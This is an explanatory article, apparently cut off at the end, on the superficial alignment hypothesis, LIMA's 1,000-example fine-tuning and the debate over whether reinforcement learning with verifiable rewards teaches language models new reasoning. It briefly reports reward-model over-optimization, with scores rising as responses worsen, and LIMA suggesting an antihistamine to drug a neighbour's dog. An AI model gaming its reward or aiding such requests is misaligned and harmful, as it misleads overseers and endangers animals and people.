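# The superficial alignment hypothesis and the debate over what reinforcement learning adds to language models

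## How a language model is trained, and the terms of the dispute

The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns almost everything it knows in the first and largest stage of training, and that later stages mainly teach it how to answer. In 2025 other researchers made a similar claim about the reinforcement learning that developers use to make models better at mathematics and programming. Both claims raise the question of whether a model that does better after further training has learned something new or has started to show abilities it already had.

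### Pretraining and the base model

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text about as long as a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The program may always pick the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Or it may pick at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer on every attempt. A setting called the temperature controls how often the program then picks less probable tokens.

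Pretraining shapes those probabilities. The model contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. At each position in a vast body of web pages, books and code, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually follows a little more probable. Many current models train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026). No one marks which passages are true or useful. The model acquires knowledge because knowing some history or algebra helps it predict the next token of a history book or a worked equation.

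Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model began with George W. Bush, moved on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, and ended with what looks like stray text from an online calendar page. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had also been through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models gave the right answer, but this is one easy fact and tells us little about harder abilities.

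Base models handle questions less well than half-finished sentences. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that they tend to repeat the question, add further questions, supply more background to it, or give answers that people find incoherent or unhelpful. This is expected of a system built to continue documents, since a question on an exam sheet is most likely to be followed by another question. It makes base models hard to test, because a wrong answer may mean that the model lacks the ability or only that it continued the wrong kind of document.

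One remedy is in-context learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user puts instructions or worked examples into the prompt, and the model continues the text accordingly. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used examples that contained a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps written out before the answer. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. Today's reasoning models produce long chains of thought without examples in the prompt, and much of the dispute is about whether training gave them that ability or only made them use it habitually.

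Post-training means all training after pretraining, though the boundary is blurry. Developers now often finish pretraining with a richer selection of high-quality text, and Lambert counts this "mid-training" among post-training techniques. A recent base model may therefore already have had some of the training that older models got only in post-training.

### Fine-tuning on examples and on preferences

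Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a response that they would like the model to give, and continue training on these pairs. The objective is still next-token prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^*$ the example response, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to each token. The loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to each successive token of the example, so training gives the model a specific target token at every position. Because the example comes from outside the model, it may contain a fact or a method that the model would never have produced by itself.

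The response can also come from another model. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger. The term goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which described compressing the knowledge of a group of models into one. With reasoning models, distillation is mostly supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's long chains of thought. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for instance, is a small mathematics model trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Because the student's improvement may come from the teacher, distillation is a useful comparison for methods in which a model learns from its own attempts.

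Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can write down, such as whether an explanation of the moon landing would work for a six-year-old. In the standard recipe it starts from a model that supervised fine-tuning has already taught to answer questions. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns each response a number. The larger the gap between two scores, the higher the probability that the reward model gives to a person preferring the higher-scoring response. In the last step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely:

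$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

RLHF gives the model one score for a whole response, while supervised fine-tuning gives it a target for every token. The score gives the model nothing to copy, but it shows which responses to avoid, which written examples cannot do. The score comes from a reward model that only approximates what people want, so if training optimizes too heavily for it, the scores keep rising while the responses get worse.

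### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks the approximation is unnecessary. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run a piece of code against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its name from *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on the Tülu 3 models, whose developers kept the RLHF set-up and put a checking function where the reward model had been. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the objective as

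$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r]\right], \qquad r = V(x,y) \in \{0,1\}$$

For a problem $x$ from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, the model uses its current weights to write an answer $y$. The checker $V$ returns 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. $J$ is the average score over all the problems and all the answers the model might write, which is the chance that a single attempt at a randomly chosen training problem succeeds. The goal of training is to raise $J$.

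Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less so. The weight applies to the whole attempt, including any mistakes in a chain of thought that happened to reach the right number, because the checker tests only the final answer.

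Now suppose all eight attempts fail. Every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero and the problem contributes nothing to that round of training. Much of the later argument concerns this feature of RLVR. The model learns only from text it has produced, so the method seems able to strengthen a successful line of reasoning only after the model has produced it at least once. RLVR may still lead to something new, because the model's parameters change with each round and what it learns on one problem may carry over to another. After a thousand rounds, the model may write things that it would almost never have written at the start. Whether this happens, and how much, is an empirical question.

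It also matters where the reinforcement learning starts. In what researchers call the zero setting, developers apply RLVR directly to a base model, which allows a clean comparison of before and after. Released models have usually gone through a more complicated series of training steps. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero in the zero setting and found that its output was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the pipeline for its successor, which therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning. Reinforcement learning followed, then a second round of supervised fine-tuning, which included answers selected from the model's own output, and finally more reinforcement learning, partly for helpfulness and harmlessness. Any difference between DeepSeek-R1 and its base model is the joint effect of all these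 steps, so comparing only those two models does not show how much each step contributed.

### The benchmarks

Four sets of test questions come up again and again in this literature.

- GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, put together at OpenAI.
- MATH, which *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Many researchers test on a subset of 500, MATH500.
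- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which the MAA, the Mathematical Association of America, sets for students who do well in its easier contests. A paper has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- IFEval, by Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, has around 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words. It measures whether a response obeys the request, and a response full of errors can still pass.

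AIME is a very small benchmark. The 2024 set combines that year's two papers into 30 problems, so one problem changes a score by more than three percentage points.

### Pass@k

An ordinary benchmark score reflects one attempt per problem. It is a poor guide to what a model could already do, because it barely distinguishes a problem the model solves once in 200 attempts from one it never solves. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to evaluate Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) call the same quantity coverage in *Large Language Monkeys*.

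For a single problem the arithmetic is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. All $k$ independent attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Chen and colleagues describe a small exercise in decoding scrambled text that Codex solved in 0.5% of its samples. Pass@1 is 0.5%, so anyone who looked at a single answer would almost certainly conclude that the model cannot solve the problem. Pass@256 is $1 - 0.995^{256}$, or about 72%. The table gives the same calculation for other values of pass@1.

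| Chance per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.8% | 12% | 40% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 8% | 72% | 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 56% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 50% | 50% | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% |

Suppose RLVR moves a problem from the 0.5% row to the 50% row. By pass@1 the model has gained an ability, but by pass@1024 almost nothing has changed. One side of the dispute describes what post-training does as elicitation, which means making a model reliably show an ability that it already had on some stated test. Whether the change counts as elicitation therefore depends on the test. It does if the test is pass@1024, but a user who gets one answer, and couldn't pick out the right one among a thousand, would reasonably call it learning. RLVR directly optimizes pass@1 on the training problems, but nothing in its objective rewards a model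 for preserving a small chance of success on a problem that it mostly fails.

Three technical points affect how far one can trust a pass@k figure. The formula holds problem by problem and not for a benchmark's average score. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its score is 50% at every $k$, whereas putting $p = 0.5$ into the formula would predict nearly 100%. To estimate the figure properly, Chen and colleagues draw $n$ samples for each problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the correct ones, $c$, and compute

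$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain a correct one. They then average over the problems.

Second, a score of zero does not prove that the model has no chance of solving a problem. With 256 samples, about 28% of experiments on the problem from the worked case would still produce no correct answer, and the experimenter would classify it as unsolvable.

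Lucky guesses, on the other hand, can make a model look more capable than it is. A program that named random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would hit the answer to a given AIME question at least once in 256 tries about 23% of the time, and in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Language models do not guess uniformly, so these figures only illustrate the risk. Still, a right answer among many samples is weaker evidence of ability in mathematics than in programming, where a lucky guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests. To address this, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind the correct answers to a subset of the hardest problems.

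## The 2023 hypothesis and its restatement for reinforcement learning

The superficial alignment hypothesis began as a claim about how little training it takes to turn a base model into a chatbot. In *LIMA* (short for "less is more for alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a large base model on 1,000 examples, and human judges often rated its answers at least as highly as those of commercial chatbots. In 2025, other researchers made a similar claim about reinforcement learning. Some built openly on *LIMA*, while others did not mention it.

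### The wording of 2023

Zhou and colleagues hypothesized that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people.

In the superficial alignment hypothesis, "alignment" means fitting a model to its tasks and to its users' preferences, through supervised fine-tuning or RLHF. AI safety researchers use the same word for whether a system pursues the goals its developers intend. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses "adapting" instead to avoid confusion.

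The phrase about formats fits how base models continue documents. On this view, a helpful reply is already one of the ways a base model could continue after a question, and fine-tuning moves most of the probability onto it.

Zhou and colleagues inferred that if the hypothesis is correct, and alignment is largely about learning style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model. This assumes that style can be learned from few examples, which the hypothesis itself does not state. The paper's wording also varies. In the introduction, alignment teaches "the style or format" and so exposes what the model acquired earlier, while the abstract concludes only that pretraining supplies almost all knowledge and does not mention capabilities. People who quote different parts of the paper may therefore be defending different claims.

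### Words without definitions

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" have no precise meaning in the hypothesis. All three ambiguities matter to the later dispute.

Suppose a model correctly completes "The capital of Australia is" but fails when asked which lake is in the middle of Australia's capital. It may lack the fact about the lake, or it may have both facts and fail to combine them. In the second case, whether pretraining supplied the knowledge depends on whether knowledge means having the facts or being able to use them together.

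What counts as a capability, like what counts as elicitation, depends on the choice of test. A defender of the hypothesis could claim that a model already had a capability if it succeeds with worked examples in the prompt, in one of 500 samples, or only after brief fine-tuning. The last test would make the hypothesis almost impossible to refute, because any gain from a short round of training would count as evidence that the model already had the ability.

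"Format" might mean only tone and layout, or it might include the habit of writing a chain of thought, which changes which problems a model gets right. Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 of their example answers by hand in a uniform style, often acknowledging the question before answering it. In preliminary experiments, the consistent format generally improved the model's performance, and they guessed that it helps the model form a chain of thought. If a format can do that, teaching a format is hard to distinguish from teaching a capability.

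The hypothesis also doesn't define how to measure "almost entirely". Supporters have measured it in at least three ways, showing that a model can be adapted with a few examples, by changing a small fraction of its parameters, or with a well-chosen prompt and no parameter changes. These may not be measures of the same thing. A common technique called LoRA trains a small add-on with less than 1% as many parameters as the model, but 1% of a 7-billion-parameter model is still 70 million parameters, which can store a lot of new information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to put all three kinds of evidence on one scale, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score.

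### Three claims in one

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, broke the hypothesis and its corollary into three claims:

- A model learns its knowledge entirely in pretraining.
- Post-training is largely about style and teaches the model no new capability.
- A small number of examples can saturate a model's performance on a task, so that more examples bring little further gain.

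Their wording is stricter than the original in two places. Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely", so a model that learns a hundred new facts in fine-tuning would contradict the stricter version but not the original. They also predicted only that a small set of examples would be enough to tune a model, so a larger set could still tune it better. Vergara-Browne and colleagues include a target score in their definition to avoid the saturation reading, because some tasks may need a great deal of information for the last few points.

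Any of the three claims can fail while another holds. Pretraining might supply every fact a model has while post-training still teaches it a skill. For example, a model could know all the theorems needed for a competition problem but learn to chain them into a proof only during fine-tuning. A model can also gain facts without gaining skills, for instance by fine-tuning on news published after its pretraining.

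The claim about small numbers of examples is just as independent. Making a rare success reliable may take an enormous amount of training, even though the model learns nothing new as measured by pass@1024. Conversely, a few examples can add knowledge, since one sentence can state a fact that is new to the model. The number of examples is also a poor measure of how much text they contain. LIMA's 1,000 training examples total roughly 750,000 tokens.

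Success or failure with a small training set doesn't settle much about where a model's abilities come from. Zhou and colleagues wrote that their result "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but fine-tuning could also succeed with 1,000 examples if it taught new things efficiently. When a small set falls short, the model may already have the ability but need more data to use it reliably.

Raghavendra and colleagues ran into this difficulty in their own results. On grade-school mathematics, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added more. They concluded that a model does not learn its capabilities entirely in pretraining, because in post-training it can improve its reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". A defender of the hypothesis could accept the second alternative, since a model can only learn to apply an ability it already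 has.

In a later summary of his research, Raghavendra wrote that many of a base model's abilities are hidden and hard to use, so it is hard to say whether the model has learned a capability at all. One of his examples is that a base model generally does not write a good rap song in the style of Shakespeare when asked, even though Shakespeare's poems are all over the internet.

### Lambert's elicitation theory

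Nathan Lambert, one of the developers of Tülu 3, discussed the hypothesis in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, published in his newsletter Interconnects on 10 March 2025. He theorises that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours already in the base model. He compares this with Formula 1 racing, in which teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then spend the season improving aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams, he writes, gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next. His own team raised the average evaluation score of its OLMoE Instruct model from 35 to 48 through better post-training, while leaving most of pretraining unchanged. This shows how much post-training can add from a nearly fixed starting point, but not whether it elicited existing skills or taught new ones, since either could raise the score.

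Lambert calls the superficial alignment hypothesis another name for this theory, but a few paragraphs later calls the hypothesis wrong. These statements are easier to reconcile with the three claims in mind.

He keeps the idea that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining and that post-training mostly brings them out. He also accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially. But he rejects the word "superficial" and the advice that readers took from it. He notes that small training sets did well on narrow evaluations such as AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, which reward good chat responses, and that success there does not always carry over to harder tasks. He says this is why Meta would not train its Llama chat models on the LIMA dataset alone. He also points out that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can lead a base model to write out full chains of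 thought and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. In his view, the idea that post-training is "just for vibes" is wrong in the same way as the hypothesis.

Raghavendra and colleagues had combined "largely about style" and "no new capability" in a single claim. Lambert denies that post-training is largely about style but accepts, as a working assumption, that it mostly adds no new abilities. His disagreement with Zhou and colleagues is therefore mainly about how much it matters to bring out an existing ability and how much data that takes.

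Lambert regards reinforcement learning as the best evidence for his theory. Developers used to teach models mathematics with millions of supervised examples. Now they let a model try different approaches to a few thousand problems, and it reaches far higher peak performance. He infers that the model is reinforcing behaviours "already latent in the pretraining dataset". This inference has some merit, because a checker's verdict contains no text to copy, so the improvement may come from what the model could already write.

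But the number of problems understates the amount of training. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained on 2,000 problems for 450 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each. That makes 460,800 marked attempts, or about 230 per problem. A small number of problems is therefore weak evidence that the model had little to learn. Lambert also reports no experiment in which the same base model received both kinds of training, so differences between base models may explain part of the gap. And a model may be unable to produce a behaviour that is latent in its pretraining data. For example, a proof technique may appear in a few web pages that the model saw but never in its answers.

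He reports the counterargument that post-training teaches specific skills. Its supporters point to the very large fine-tuning sets of earlier open models. One of his examples, OpenMathInstruct 2, showed gains with up to 14.3 million instructions. He replies that most of those gains came from the early increases in data, and that by a rough industry norm about a million prompts are enough for excellent instruction tuning. That is still a thousand times as many as the LIMA experiment used, so this defence of elicitation gives up the corollary that a small training set is enough.

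He concedes, citing Raghavendra and colleagues, that post-training can teach new skills. But it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new, and he thinks it is often safer to assume that the model saw it in pretraining. He also argues that eliciting skills is far more efficient than teaching them, though the balance may eventually shift. In this form, the theory is about where developers get the most for their effort, so it is compatible with quite a few demonstrations of genuine learning. Answering whether reinforcement learning can ever teach a new ability requires a stronger claim.

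### The claim about reinforcement learning

Yue and colleagues made such a claim. They concluded that the base model can already generate the reasoning paths of models trained with RLVR, and that its ability sets the limit for theirs. The claim is meaningful only with a limit on the number of samples because, as they note, even a program that picked tokens uniformly at random would find a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. They therefore base the claim on 128 to 1,024 samples per problem, which is a practical number to draw, whereas the 2023 hypothesis specified no such limit.

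| | The 2023 hypothesis | The 2025 claim about RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| What pretraining supplies | Almost all knowledge and capabilities | The reasoning paths that the trained model will use, each with some chance of appearing in a sample |
| What later training changes | The format in which the model answers users | The chance that one attempt reaches a correct answer |
| Training signal | Example responses to imitate | A program's verdict, right or wrong, on the model's own attempts |
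| How researchers score success | Human or AI judges compare two responses | Pass@k, usually at small and large k |

Both the 2023 hypothesis and its restatement for reinforcement learning hold that pretraining provides a range of possible outputs and later training selects from it. The outputs are kinds of document in the 2023 hypothesis and lines of reasoning in the restatement. The two claims also use different scores, which matters at least as much. Someone who compares two answers may prefer the clearer one even if it is wrong, so preference scores are a poor way to detect a gain or loss of ability. Pass@k doesn't depend on presentation as long as the checker can find the answer, but at large k it doesn't measure reliability either.

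The 2025 claim is also narrower. Zhou and colleagues wrote about alignment in general, including supervised fine-tuning, whereas Yue and colleagues limit their claim to RLVR as developers currently practise it. They also hold that distillation from a stronger model can introduce reasoning patterns that the student lacked. That would contradict a general version of the 2023 hypothesis in which no kind of post-training adds capabilities.

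Yue and colleagues also explain why RLVR might have this limit when other reinforcement learning does not. Programs that learned Go or Atari games from scratch kept improving with no obvious ceiling. A language model, they argue, has vastly more possible moves, since it can write any token at every step, and it could hardly find a correct answer without its pretraining to guide it. But pretraining also keeps the model close to what it already tends to write. Attempts that stray far from this are mostly nonsense, so the checker marks them wrong and training makes them rarer still. The argument is weaker after many rounds of training, when the model is no longer learning from the base model's attempts. They suggest that better exploration, or letting the model act repeatedly and learn from feedback, might lift the limit.

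Because the two claims differ, evidence against one may not affect the other. If supervised fine-tuning teaches a model about a hundred recent news events, that counts against the strict 2023 claim about knowledge but is irrelevant to RLVR. If RLVR produced a model that regularly solved problems on which the base model failed 1,024 times, Yue and colleagues would be wrong about that training run, but the LIMA result about chatbots would still hold.

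### Inheritance and resemblance

The 2023 hypothesis is a direct precursor of some of the later work. *LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the LIMA idea to mathematics. It cites LIMA and compares the two papers in a table, and its corresponding author, Pengfei Liu, was LIMA's second author. Its hypothesis is that a few hundred well-chosen solutions can bring out complex reasoning if the model has enough relevant knowledge from pretraining and enough room to write long chains of thought. The paper also extends this hypothesis to reinforcement learning, which it describes as a computationally intensive way for systems such as DeepSeek-R1 to search for lines of reasoning that activate abilities the model already has.

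Lambert's essay, which appeared after LIMO and mentions it in a footnote, belongs to the same line of work. He quotes the 2023 definition in full and thanks Raghavendra for an email exchange.

The paper by Yue and colleagues is a different case. Neither its main text nor its longer review of related work in Appendix B discusses the superficial alignment hypothesis, and its reference list includes neither LIMA, nor LIMO, nor the paper by Raghavendra and colleagues. The authors place themselves in two other lines of research:

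- One concerns reflection, the habit of reasoning models of stopping to check and revise their work. They cite three papers from 2025, by Liu and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Shah and colleagues, for the view that this habit comes from the base model.
- The other concerns falling pass@k scores. Dang and colleagues had seen pass@k drop after reinforcement learning in a very small model on GSM8K, and the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024 had reported a similar trend in one instruction-tuned model on two mathematics benchmarks.

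The authors do not cite LIMA, so they did not present their finding as a continuation of it, though they may have read such a well-known paper. The sources they name are enough to explain their question and method. Their work has a precursor only in the sense that someone had made a similar claim earlier.

Ye and Yue also disagree about supervised fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues think fine-tuning on detailed solutions activates abilities the model already has, while Yue and colleagues think fine-tuning on a stronger model's chains of thought adds new ones. Both groups could be right about their own cases, since a model may already know how to solve some problems and need to learn a new method for others.

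*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) explicitly connects the 2023 hypothesis to reinforcement learning and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Yue and colleagues. It cites both LIMA and Raghavendra and colleagues, and applies their distinction between style and reasoning to supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It concludes that a small amount of supervised fine-tuning teaches the structure of the output and that reinforcement learning then improves the reasoning, which is much the same division Raghavendra had described in his summary. The experiments used a single base model, OLMo-2-1B, with about a billion parameters, and the paper leaves it as a hypothesis that the pattern extends to other kinds of reasoning.

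## Fine-tuning a chatbot on 1,000 examples

In the spring of 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested their corollary about small training sets on LLaMa 65B, a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it without reinforcement learning, named the chatbot LIMA, and asked people to compare its answers with those of five other systems.

### The training set

They took 750 of the 1,000 examples from websites and wrote or selected the other 250 by hand.

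| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology forums | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other forums | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| Prompts and answers by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

Zhou and colleagues chose the examples with the hypothesis in mind. If fine-tuning teaches a format, the responses should all look alike, while the prompts should vary enough for the model to learn that the format applies everywhere. They sampled evenly across Stack Exchange's communities, so that programming would not dominate, and kept only answers with a score of at least 10. They removed answers that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers. The remaining answers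 already read much like an assistant's. On Reddit, where the most popular replies are often jokes, they picked the stories by hand. Thirteen of the prompts were toxic or malicious, and the researchers wrote replies that refused some or all of the request.

The wikiHow articles are a fifth of the examples but, because they are so long, about half of the text.

### Training

With 32 examples in each batch, one pass through the data takes about 31 updates of the model's weights. Zhou and colleagues trained for 15 passes but chose the final model from between the fifth and tenth, so LIMA is its base model plus at most about 310 updates.

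The researchers decided by hand when to stop training because the usual signal was misleading. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, and when it rises during fine-tuning, developers normally conclude that the model is memorising its examples. The model's perplexity on 2,000 unseen Stack Exchange examples rose as training went on, but so did ChatGPT's ratings of LIMA's answers. So the researchers judged the model's responses to a separate set of 50 prompts themselves.

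### The comparison with other chatbots

The test had 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit's r/AskReddit and 230 written by the researchers. Each system gave one response to each prompt. Crowd workers saw LIMA's response beside another system's and marked either one or neither as significantly better.

Zhou and colleagues collected all the competing responses in April 2023, so the results apply to the chatbots as they were that month. DaVinci003 was an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and Bard was Google's chatbot. For Alpaca 65B, the researchers fine-tuned the same LLaMa base model on the existing Alpaca dataset of 52,000 examples.

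| Compared with | LIMA better | Neither | Other system better | LIMA equal or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% |

The figures in Zhou and colleagues' abstract come from the last column, which counts ties in LIMA's favour. The 43% against GPT-4 consists of 18% wins and 25% ties, and GPT-4 won about three times as often as LIMA. LIMA's nine-point lead over DaVinci003 and nine-point deficit to Bard could both be due to chance, since the margin of error on such a gap is about ten points with 300 judgements. So LIMA was roughly level with DaVinci003 and Bard and clearly behind Claude and GPT-4, which is still a remarkable result for a thousand examples.

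The paper's stated aim was to measure how much pretraining and later training each matter, but most of these comparisons are badly suited to that. Four of the five competitors differed from LIMA in both base model and post-training, so either could explain a win or a loss. Claude beat LIMA more than twice as often as it lost, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion. Zhou and colleagues describe Claude as a model with 52 billion parameters, fewer than LIMA's 65 billion, and it had been through reinforcement learning. Anthropic may have had better pretraining data, but the gap could equally reflect the effect of extensive post-training.

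Only the comparison with Alpaca 65B uses the same base model for both chatbots. LIMA won with 1,000 training examples to Alpaca's 52,000, but the difference in the amount of text is much smaller. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average response is under 70 tokens in Alpaca's data and 531 in LIMA's, so Alpaca has less than seven times as much response text.

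Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, on only the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model won 72% of comparisons against one trained on all 52,000 examples and lost 15%. People also preferred it, in 71% of 425 judgements. The remaining 51,000 examples made the chatbot worse, probably because they taught it to give short answers. The same model also beat one trained on LIMA's data, winning 46% of comparisons and losing 28%. These results support the idea that a thousand examples can be enough, but they cast doubt on Zhou and colleagues' view that LIMA's success came from careful curation.

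### How close the test was to the training data

Two groups of the researchers wrote prompts, Group A for the training set and Group B for the test. In a footnote, Zhou and colleagues report "significant contact between the groups" beforehand, which gave them shared assumptions that are visible in the data. This could have made the test easier, since Group B wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts and a small training set is more likely to be enough if it covers the kinds of request in the test.

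The researchers graded 50 random LIMA responses and judged that 44 met the requirements of the prompt, including 25 that were excellent. For 43 of the 50 prompts, the training set contained an example with a somewhat related format, such as a letter or a piece of advice. They then tested LIMA on 20 prompts with no related training example. It met the requirements in 16 cases, with 9 excellent responses. That is slightly worse (80% against 88%), but 20 prompts are too few for the difference to mean much. The result suggests that LIMA could handle unfamiliar kinds of request. One of its successes was a stand-up routine about a Californian energy company in the style of George Carlin.

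LIMA did less well on prompts that called for a refusal. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When one user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet, LIMA recommended an antihistamine. The 13 refusals in its training data were not enough to make it refuse reliably, so whether 1,000 examples "sufficiently" tune a model depends on the behaviour.

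### Variety, quality and quantity

To find out why so little data worked, Zhou and colleagues varied the training set. For these experiments they used a LLaMa model with 7 billion parameters and trained it on at least 2,000 examples, because results were less stable with 1,000. The model wrote five responses to each test prompt, and ChatGPT rated their helpfulness from 1 to 6.

Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples led to significantly higher ratings than training on 2,000 wikiHow examples, which are all "how to" questions. The researchers take this as evidence that variety helps, although they acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways. Removing the quality and style filters from the Stack Exchange data lowered ratings by about half a point. Ratings stayed flat when the researchers increased the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold.

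The plateau is the most direct evidence that there was little left to teach, but it depends heavily on ChatGPT's rating instructions. A response earned a 5 if it was clear, complete and insightful but not well organised. To earn a 6, it also had to be easy to read, with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. The scale had no criterion for accuracy, so a model could have kept improving at algebra or learning more history without its rating changing. The extra examples also all came from one source, so the experiment shows the effect of adding more of the same data. Zhou and colleagues similarly conclude that more data helps if the prompts also become more diverse.

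### Thirty conversations

Each of the 1,000 examples was a single prompt with a single response, but LIMA could still hold a limited conversation and refer back to earlier turns. In ten live chats, 15 of its 42 responses failed to do what the user had asked, and in six of the chats the first failure came within three exchanges.

The researchers then prepared 30 conversations, writing ten themselves and editing twenty from Stack Exchange comment threads. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the combined 1,030 examples and held ten more chats that began with the same prompts as before. The share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 responses to 1 in 46. They judged the new model significantly better in seven of the ten conversations and tied in the other three.

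In one chat, for example, the user asked each model to turn its answer about time travel into a fictional essay. The original LIMA largely repeated its answer and added a remark about its unreliable time machine. The new model wrote a story in which the narrator arrives in ancient Egypt and dines with Imhotep.

LIMA had been unreliable when a prompt prescribed the structure of the answer. The researchers then made an even smaller addition of six examples with such requirements, including a product page with set headings. After that, the model could write a marketing plan with the five sections a user had listed, although its training set contained no marketing plans. The researchers tried only a few prompts of this kind and report no score.

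Ten chats are a tiny sample, and the turns within a chat are not independent. Still, I think this result is better evidence for the hypothesis than the comparison with GPT-4.

The comparison keeps the base model and almost all of the data the same, and thirty conversations contain very little knowledge. The base model had presumably seen many dialogues in pretraining, so the simplest explanation is that the new examples taught it which of its existing behaviours to use. A sceptic could still argue that keeping track of a conversation is a capability.

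### From little data to latent ability

The argument that Zhou and colleagues build on these results has three steps:

1. A thousand examples were enough to make a base model competitive with leading chatbots.
2. A thousand examples can teach a model only a little.
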